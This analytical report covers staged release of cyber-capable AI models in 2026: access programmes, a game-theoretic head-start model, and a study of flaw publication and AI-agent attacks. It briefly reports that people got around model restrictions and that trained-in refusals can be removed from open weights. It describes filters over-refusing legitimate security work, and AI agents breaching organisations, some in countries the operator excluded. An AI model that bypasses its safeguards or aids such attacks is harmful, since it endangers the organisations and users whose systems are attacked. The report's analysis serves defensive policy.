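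| Choice | Vetted defenders | Other defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Previous | Previous | Previous |
| Vetted defenders first | New | Previous | Previous |
| Release with restrictions | New, if exempted | Mostly previous | Mostly previous, unless they bypass the restrictions |
| Publish the weights | New | New | New |

Withholding the model denies attackers its capabilities only until a rival releases one as good, and it also delays repairs. Restrictions give defenders an advantage only if they hinder attackers more. A filter can screen requests by their content but not by their purpose, so it also blocks a lot of legitimate security work unless the developer exempts people it has vetted.

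Publishing the weights is the only choice a developer can't reverse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that users can often easily remove any refusals trained into it.

### How access widened during 2026

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it gave access to its Mythos Preview model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make this model generally available, but hoped to release others of similar ability once it had better safeguards.

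In May, OpenAI launched its own access programme, Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). By then Anthropic had also started a Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safeguards on its public models for security professionals.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company also wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

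One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were robust enough for public release. When a filter detected a request related to cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Glasswing members got the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5, without the cyber restrictions.

Both models were available for only three days. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later posts. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's restrictions. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same flaws.

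Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable returned worldwide the next day. It had a stricter filter, which also blocked more harmless requests. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

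On 10 August, days after announcing that it would delay Astra because of the model's hacking ability, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes them:

- Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is meant for finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches and responding to attacks.
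- Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests to write exploits or test live systems.

In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2.0% for Blue users and 1.5% for the public. Blue thus helps defenders find and fix flaws but gives them hardly any more help with exploits than the public gets. That fits Chauvin's view that exploit writing mostly favours attackers. Fable's filters are stricter and also block requests to find vulnerabilities.

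Both Daybreak tiers require identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations, and individual users have needed hardware security keys since September.

Later in August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's abilities without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have the model scan their code through Claude Security, but they receive only findings and suggested patches and can't ask for an exploit. This lets the company serve many more defenders with less risk. A list of flaws is useful to attackers too, so the safeguard depends partly on customers scanning only code they own, which is hard to enforce for open-source code that anyone can copy.

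On 6 October Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members to one of them, Specialized Access. Vetted organisations pay from $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) for the current model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview.

### A game about when to release

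Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Oracle's Gambit* how long a defender's head start should last. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it. The developer goes first and chooses the number of weeks, $W$, during which only the defender has the new model. If $W$ is zero, both sides get the model at once. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

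The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws. Each week, each side can try one step on one flaw, and the chance of success depends on the AI model that side uses. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and publish it. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.

Once the attacker has an exploit, each attack does damage in proportion to the share of systems without the patch. After publication that share falls by about 11 percentage points a week and reaches zero after nine weeks. The developer chooses $W$ to maximise

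$$U(W) = u(W) - cW$$

where $u(W)$ is the defender's welfare (a negative number, since it consists of losses) and $c$ is what each week of delay costs the developer.

Nobody can observe the weekly chances of success directly. Landolt and colleagues had a panel of five simulated experts estimate them from benchmark results and other evidence. All five were the language model GPT-5.1, playing roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Their average estimates for Mythos Preview and the model before it were:

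| Weekly chance of success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Writing an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Turning a patch into an exploit | 17% | 29% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Testing the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25% weekly chance of success takes four weeks on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore has an exploit after

$$\frac{1}{0.31} + \frac{1}{0.26} \approx 7.1 \text{ weeks},$$

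while a defender with the same model publishes a patch after

$$\frac{1}{0.31} + \frac{1}{0.31} + \frac{1}{0.37} + 1 \approx 10.2 \text{ weeks}.$$

The same sums for one flaw, with Opus 4.6 for whoever lacks the new model, show why the gap matters so much:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Patch published | Exploit ready | Defender is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Week 13.2 | Week 11.7 | 1.5 weeks behind |
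| Both sides | Week 10.2 | Week 7.1 | 3.1 weeks behind |
| Defender only | Week 10.2 | Week 11.7 | 1.5 weeks ahead |
| Attacker only | Week 13.2 | Week 7.1 | 6.1 weeks behind |

Giving both sides the model makes the defender faster but leaves it further behind the attacker. No developer would choose the arrangement in the last row, but it applies to any defender who still lacks access when attackers get an equally good model elsewhere.

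The full game gives a similar result. In it, being one model ahead of the attacker helps the defender far more than both sides getting better models over several generations. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's loss fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from one attack on a completely unpatched flaw. When the defender had Mythos Preview but the attacker had to stay with Opus 4.6, the loss fell to 9.47 and the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

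Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps, but their own estimates suggest that this is only part of the reason. With GPT-4o, the average attacker needs about 39 weeks to write an exploit and the defender needs only 35 to publish a patch, so the defender is ahead despite having more steps. The defender falls behind with later models because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the chances of writing and testing a patch roughly triple. If a future model improved patching more than exploit writing, releasing it to everyone could help defenders.

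### How far to trust the 168 days

For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it reduces the defender's loss by 3.48 and the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the estimated abilities at random and found that some head start was best in 80–95% of cases, depending on the model.

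These percentages are less certain than they sound. The random variation reflects how much five roles played by one language model disagreed, so it can't account for an error all five share.

The length of the window also depends on the cost of delay, for which there are no public data. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and picked one at which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. The best window gets longer as the cost falls. They accept that their result supports a strategy rather than a precise duration.

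The game's assumption about patching is optimistic. In the game, everyone has fixed a flaw after 63 days, but in the data behind that figure, 63 days was the average time organisations took, and some real systems never get the patch.

The game also has a single defender, who owns all the software and gets the model at once, whereas Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and left out almost everyone else. The defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues argue that this makes the defender too strong but doesn't affect the benefit of a head start. They seem right about the direction of the effect, though perhaps not its size.

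The most serious omission is other developers. In the game, the attacker can use only the old model until the window closes, however long that is.

### How long a head start lasts

Attackers can catch up by using a rival's model, getting hold of the restricted one, or waiting for open weights.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks. It appeared in the same month, April, and matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, but not its exploit writing. By June, GPT-5.5 was available to the public. Anthropic's own restricted release, Fable 5, came nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. A restricted release doesn't end the head start, but it lets attackers try to get around the restrictions. Before Fable's release, outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so without finding a method that worked universally.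 AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out.

Attackers could also steal or buy a vetted user's account, which gets more likely as access widens. If each organisation had an independent 0.5% chance per month of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss in a given month would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. A developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but it can't recall stolen weights.

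Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on its outputs. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's general and programming answers, which would explain its weaker cyber scores. If so, restricting a model's cyber use also makes its cyber abilities harder to copy.

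Open weights are the firmest limit on staged access, because no vetting or filter applies to them. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held", because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, had matched Mythos 5 from June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index of cyber benchmarks and puts another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

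The lag between the best closed and open models has shortened, but the gap in ability has held or even grown by one rough measure, the length of the cyber tasks they can do. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 8 months for that length, a lag of 6 to 10 months meant that the best closed models could do tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open ones could. At the newer doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The shorter lag gives defenders less time to use the closed models' advantage before open models catch up.

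Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released about seven months after the Glasswing announcement. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack in AISI's test cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tasks.

### What defenders can repair in that time

At the pace of Glasswing's open-source reports, maintainers would patch about 550 flaws in 168 days while some 3,600 reports arrived. Users then have to install the patches. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day of the head start and publish a patch two weeks later. The share of systems still unpatched when the head start ends depends on how fast users install it:

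| Length of head start | Half of users patch within 100 days | Half of users patch within 43 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days (until Fable 5) | 71% | 45% |
| 168 days (Landolt and colleagues) | 34% | 8% |
| 210 days (until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights) | 26% | 4% |

The first column uses Lohn and Jackson's deployment curve, and the second uses the same curve with Verizon's median. Even the longest head start leaves a quarter of slow users exposed, and users have less time to install patches for flaws that defenders find later. Faster installation would help these users more than a few extra weeks of exclusive access.

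A head start also protects users while they install patches, because attackers with weaker models turn fewer patches into exploits, as Anthropic's Firefox test showed.

### Favoured firms and countries

Staged access gives AI companies power over their customers' competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that security firms' competitive advantage used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. The first Glasswing partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors could reasonably object. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations that joined in June, which makes the selection hard for outsiders to judge.

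The best defence of the choice is that fixing widely used software protects people who never see the model. A patch to Windows or Linux helps a hospital in any country. This justifies starting with the makers of such software, but it is a weaker reason to favour one security vendor over another. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right organisation to run large security projects like this. Such a body could also set and publish criteria for access. Firms have been able to apply since October, which makes the process more open, but the developer still decides which of them get access.

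Countries have a similar complaint. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days after the expansion, the US government's order cut off every foreign user, and US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. A foreign power company that had built its defences around the model would have suddenly lost access to it. American users lost access too, but their own government made the decision.

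Open weights address this objection better than any access programme can. The benefits AISI lists include that users can run the model privately and that no provider can change or discontinue it. A defender outside the US could keep an open-weight model as a backup, even if it is half a year behind.

### Small maintainers and independent researchers

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, roughly one in a thousand of those who would probably need such tools. Individual researchers found more than half of the published flaws in Mosk's sample, so denying them access could deprive defenders of a lot of skill.

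Developers have partly solved this problem. Daybreak accepts approved individuals, and open-source maintainers can apply for Claude through a separate programme. Scanning products reach companies that would never pass the vetting for direct access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the company also puts its cyber models into security firms' products. Many small maintainers already have too many reports, so they may gain more from people who verify and fix flaws than from a better scanner.

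Restrictions also slow down unvetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates. Anthropic reports that Fable's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but most users never ask about security, so the share must be far higher for someone who does so all day.

How much the delay hurts defenders depends on which model attackers have. In the single-flaw race, a defender without the new model is 1.5 weeks behind an attacker who also lacks it. If the developer released the model to both, the defender would be 3.1 weeks behind, so the defender is better off when neither has it. But if attackers get an equal model elsewhere while the defender is still waiting, the defender is 6.1 weeks behind. Developers should therefore widen access before attackers catch up, even at a higher risk of leaks. Anthropic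 opened applications for Mythos 5.1 only about a month before the weights of a comparable open model came out. Nobody could have known that date in advance, but since July, estimates of how far open models lag had pointed to autumn or winter.

### The case for wide release

Some people would skip the head start for selected partners and let everyone search at once. More defenders could then scan the obscure programs that those partners ignore. If attackers had the same models, they would also find more of the same flaws as defenders, and the extra searching could bring forward the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model after which attackers have fewer zero-days. Open models also make repeated scans cheap. AISI estimated that a long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the weaker open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

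This argument is strongest for finding flaws in maintained software that users update quickly. It is much weaker for writing exploits, and for software that users patch late or never. In those cases, a wide release speeds up attacks more than repairs.

Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* in October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures. Lambert sees the strain on security responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people are helping to patch the internet, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

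If it's unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a model, that is a reason to restrict its release at first rather than publish the weights. The developer can loosen the filters or publish the weights later if the restrictions prove too cautious, but it can't take back published weights if attackers gain more than expected. Waiting is less useful once a comparable open model exists, because attackers can use that one instead. Restrictions on the closed model then mainly hold back defenders who can't or won't run the open one.

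## What has been observed since April 2026

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected firms first, so comparing them with other firms can show what early access changes. Mosk made this comparison in November 2026 and found that the firms with access published far more flaws, with no sign that attackers exploited the extra ones. Reports of attacks from the autumn are more worrying, but they mostly concern later months and different software than the comparison covered.

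### Comparing firms with and without the model

The 13 firms with access were Anthropic, the eleven partners it named in April, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join later. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but the nine in the data had only ten flaws in total during the period, and including them barely changes the results. A second comparison uses 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. That comparison ends in May because some of them may have got access to the model when Project Glasswing expanded in June.

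The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. For firm $i$ in month $t$, Mosk estimates

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws published in the firm's products that month. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for firms that always publish many flaws, $\delta_t$ for months in which everyone publishes more, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance. $G_{it}$ is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures the extra growth that comes with access. Suppose a firm with the model goes from 30 flaws a month to 90, while Chinese firms go from 6 to 9. The first count has tripled and the second has grown by half, so the method credits access with roughly a doubling.

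This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Mosk found no significant divergence between them in the months before the partners got access, and no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier. He also checked whether China had started to hold flaws back, which would have made the other firms' growth look too large, but publications about Chinese products rose from 157 a month before the launch to 193 after it.

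### How many more flaws the firms published

Mosk estimates $\beta$ at 0.784, comparing the six months after the launch with the six months before. Since $e^{0.784} \approx 2.2$, the firms with access published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their counts had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms' counts. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms gives a ratio between 2.0 and 2.4, so the result doesn't depend on any single company.

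The number of high-impact flaws rose about 2.5 times, so the extra flaws were not mostly trivial. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which shows that the firms were not just publishing old reports they had held back.

The average hides large differences between firms, as a few examples from Mosk's data show:

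| Flaws published per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (early access) | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google (early access) | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple (early access) | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation (early access) | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (comparison) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe (comparison) | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Huawei (comparison) | 19 | 16 | 12 |

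Oracle wasn't one of the 13, but its figure for the summer is higher than Microsoft's or Google's. This is why the second comparison has to stop in May. It also shows that a firm could publish many more flaws by the summer without being in the first group.

The headline number doesn't show how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview itself. The best evidence that the model mattered is that the firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws a month per firm before the launch and 32 after it. But individual outside researchers, who didn't have the model, also went from finding 11 flaws a month per firm in these firms' products to finding 33. The firms' early access might have helped them process these researchers' reports faster, but better public models and the publicity around Mythos Preview are more likely explanations for that rise.

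Another check supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February and was available to anyone outside the barred countries. When Mosk allows for a separate change from that month, the increase he attributes to Mythos Preview falls from about 120% to 63%. This may overcorrect, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

Compared with the 26 large firms, the increase was only about 40%, but that estimate covers just April and May, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also fairly small. Estimates of the effect of access range from 40% to 120%, and the lower half seems more plausible for Mythos Preview alone.

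### Repair, and the flaws nobody outside can see

The increase in findings overwhelmed many open-source maintainers, but Mosk found no sign that it overwhelmed the people who fix flaws at the large firms. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and publishes each one after the maker ships a fix. For 658 such flaws, the firms with access took no longer to ship a fix than before, relative to other makers, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users also kept up, with a median delay of one day before they shipped a fix for a published flaw from one of the 13 firms.

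These records mostly leave out the cases where a slowdown would be worst, because a flaw that a firm has found but not fixed usually has no public entry and so isn't counted in measured repair times. Mosk cites Anthropic's statement that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month, most of them still undisclosed. His estimate implies about 470 extra publications a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, even if the firms published nothing else from their new searches. The publication rate rose further over the summer, which would shorten the wait, but the partners also kept searching.

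The large firms repaired the flaws they published as quickly as before, but they may still have had a long backlog of unpublished flaws. Mosk accepts this possibility and concludes that his figures are probably a lower bound on how many flaws the firms found.

### Where outside researchers went

Outsiders have less reason to search a company's code if its own staff can search it with a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were each credited with at least one flaw in 2024 and didn't work for any of the 13 firms. Compared with researchers who had never worked on those firms' code, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. That researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code, and was no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

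This could spread the benefit of early access to companies that didn't have it, whose neglected programs attackers might otherwise pick.

The effect is small, however. For a researcher who had done most of their work on the 13 firms' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw there every two years. Some of the shift may also have started before the launch, since these researchers' share of finds in that code was already slowly falling in 2025. People who had no credits in 2024 roughly quadrupled their finds in the same firms' products, which more than made up for the decline among established specialists.

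### Fewer exploited per hundred, but not fewer exploited

Mosk uses CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues of exploited flaws to date attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited between 1% and 2% of the 13 firms' flaws within three months of publication. The table gives the change in this share after the launch, in percentage points, relative to each comparison group. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

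| When attackers exploited the flaw | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | −0.92* | −0.61 |
| Within three months of publication | −0.78 | −1.24* |
| Before or on the day of publication | −0.85* | −0.87* |

The first figure is about two thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. Every estimate is negative, but the statistical significance of the one-month and three-month results depends on the comparison group. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established" because 13 firms is a small number, and the usual calculation can make results from so few firms look more precise than they are.

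Even a real decline in this share needn't mean that defenders prevented any attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 343 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months, or 1.9%. In April and May the firms published about 675 a month. If attackers still exploited 6.5 of them, the share would be

$$\frac{6.5}{675} \approx 1.0\%.$$

The share falls by almost half even though attackers use the same number of flaws as before. Mosk's own estimate of the fall over three months is larger, about two thirds, but a fall of one half is well within its margin of error.

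The same problem affects the fall in the share of zero-days. Software makers often learn of a zero-day because someone detected an attack, but when they find a flaw by scanning their own code, usually no attacker is known to have used it. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

The number of exploited flaws is a better measure, and Mosk found no significant change in it. This result is uncertain because it rests on very few events. His figures for exploitation within three months are compatible with a range from about 68% fewer exploited flaws to 38% more, and those for exploitation within one month don't rule out a doubling. The comparison also covers only flaws published up to the end of May, so only two months of it come after the launch.

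The new searches may already have prevented some attacks without the effect being visible yet. If they remove flaws before attackers find them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but attackers probably had most of that summer's zero-days ready before the launch. The 13 firms also have only about four zero-days a month, or eight in two months. Even if the true rate hadn't changed, a two-month count would be four or fewer about 10% of the time by chance, so a halving would be weak evidence that the rate had fallen.

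### Dangerous flaws that attackers left alone

Attackers made no noticeable use of the extra flaws, even though these looked about as dangerous as earlier ones. The new flaws had about the same scores as earlier ones in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public forecast of how likely attackers are to use each flaw in the next 30 days. Researchers and others also published exploit code for about two thirds more of the 13 firms' flaws than before, roughly matching the increase in flaws, so by this measure attackers had many more opportunities.

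Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that pay best. This fits Chauvin's view that attackers in 2025 lacked the time to exploit most critical flaws. If so, the quiet summer is a poor guide to what follows, because cheap AI agents expand that capacity. The exploit code remains public, and any unpatched system is still vulnerable to it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

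The best-documented case is Cosandal and colleagues' example, a campaign in which AI agents exploited flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attacks across the internet, counted 440 compromised servers in 48 countries (*Agents Gone Wild*). *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 204 of the victims were in education, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's main customers. The agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

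The attacker collected passwords or other login details from 280 victims but gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations, or 3%. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

PaperCut confirmed in late August that attackers were exploiting the two flaws, and it released emergency patches. The flaws were therefore new, not old ones that users had failed to patch. It is less clear whether the campaign began before the patches or just after them. The published account does not show that AI found the flaws, but the use of AI in the attacks is well supported. GreyNoise identified both the agent software and the model behind it, which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents also attacked organisations in Russia and China, although the operator had put both countries on a list to avoid.

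Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations prevent and handle attacks, announced on 24 November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software originally built for authorised security tests. The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to this software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

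The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, as the title of its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, also suggests. On this account, attacks became faster, more persistent and cheaper in the autumn, but they exploited problems that organisations already knew how to fix.

Three weeks earlier, the agency's annual review had given a calmer picture of the present but a grim forecast. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials saw software makers finding and fixing many more flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. The review also said that even state-linked attackers often used flaws that victims had left unpatched although a patch was available.

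These statements measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. Existing attackers may have switched to AI tools, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total by as much. Attacks can also increase while the number of exploited flaws stays flat, if more of them use the same few flaws. Or the rise may have become clear only in November. Google's analysts had already reported more exploitation over the year, so "not yet observed" was not everyone's view.

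| Evidence | Weaknesses that attackers used | Evidence that they used AI |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut campaign | Two new flaws | Investigators identified the software and model |
| Rise since September reported by the NCSC | Known weaknesses | Victims' reports of incidents involving agent software |
| State-linked attacks in the NCSC's annual review | Often flaws with a patch that victims hadn't installed | None claimed |

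### Telling whether an attacker used AI

Speed alone is poor evidence of AI. Once an exploit exists, an ordinary script can run it against many servers within seconds, as worms did long before language models. GreyNoise identified the software and model, which is much better evidence than the 26 seconds. The attacks also hit countries the operator wanted to avoid, which suggests AI because a simple script with a correct exclusion list would have skipped those countries.

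Attackers' use of AI can also go unnoticed. An attacker who uses a model to turn a patch into an exploit, then runs the exploit by hand, may leave no trace of the model on the victim's systems. Counts of "AI attacks" therefore probably miss some of the most important uses, and they probably also include some ordinary automation. A rise in these counts may partly reflect investigators getting better at recognizing AI use.

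In judging how much harm a model does, the label matters less than what would have happened without the model. AI can make a difference even if, as the NCSC believes, the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, because more targets are worth attacking when attacks take less effort. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

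### Exploited flaws and broken-into systems

Catalogues of exploited flaws count each flaw once, however many victims it has. The PaperCut campaign would add two entries for its 395 victim organisations, the same as if it had stopped after one. In terms of the risk formula, such a catalogue shows roughly how many flaws have had any successful attacks, but not $n_i$, the number of attacks through each flaw, or $h_i$, the harm each attack does.

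The catalogues also depend on which products their maintainers monitor. CISA's catalogue contained only about a quarter of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that Mosk could identify as exploited. It listed 72% of the exploited flaws in the 13 firms' products but 6% of those in Chinese products, because the agency concentrates on what US government networks use. If attackers moved from Microsoft products to cheap routers, CISA's yearly total could fall while the number of attacks rose.

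Delays in detection differ just as much. The median exploited flaw in the 13 firms' products had public evidence of an attack by the day it was published, while for Chinese firms that evidence came 175 days after publication. A study that follows flaws for one or three months will therefore miss most attacks on Chinese routers and cameras, which people seldom update. The delay also leaves Mosk with only eight exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products in the main three-month comparison, against 59 for the firms with access.

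Financial losses would come closer to measuring harm. Insurance claims, for instance, record the cost of an attack, but they arrive months late and leave out uninsured organisations, which are often the small ones that patch slowest. Claims also rarely record which flaw the attacker used, so researchers would need to combine them with investigators' records to see what AI changed.

### Why makers can gain while users lose

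The study and the attack reports are consistent. Mosk measured whether well-resourced software makers found and fixed more flaws and whether attackers then used more of them, but not whether customers installed the fixes. The NCSC mainly sees organisations in trouble, many of which hadn't installed them.

The number of exploited flaws could stay the same while some users became much less safe. For example, suppose that in one year attackers exploit 10 zero-days and 10 n-days in a widely used product, and that each flaw leads to one break-in per 100 organisations exposed to it. Fast patchers are exposed only to the zero-days, while slow patchers are exposed to all 20 flaws.

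Now suppose that AI helps the maker find half of the zero-days before attackers do, and that attackers turn 15 patches into exploits instead of 10. Suppose also that cheap agents let attackers break into twice as many unpatched systems through each n-day.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days that attackers exploit | 10 | 5 |
| N-days that attackers exploit | 10 | 15 |
| All exploited flaws | 20 | 20 |
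| Break-ins per 100 fast patchers | 10 | 5 |
| Break-ins per 100 slow patchers | 20 | 35 |

A study like Mosk's would find no change in the number of exploited flaws, even though fast patchers would have half as many break-ins and slow patchers 75% more. On these numbers, total harm would rise if more than a quarter of organisations patched slowly.

The gain for fast patchers isn't guaranteed. If agents also doubled the number of break-ins through each zero-day, fast patchers would return to 10 per 100 and slow patchers would rise to 40. Mosk's data don't yet show a fall in zero-days, so the first row of the table is only a hope. The increase for slow patchers has more support, from the NCSC's description of attacks on familiar weaknesses and from evidence that AI makes exploits cheaper to write.

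PaperCut only partly fits this explanation. Its flaws were new, so even an organisation that always patched promptly may have been open to attack before the emergency fix arrived. PaperCut also wasn't one of the 13 firms that Mosk studied. Customers of a company like PaperCut depend on how well it searches its own code for flaws and how quickly they install its fixes. Many of the victims were schools, which can do little about how well a company checks its code and often have few staff to install fixes.
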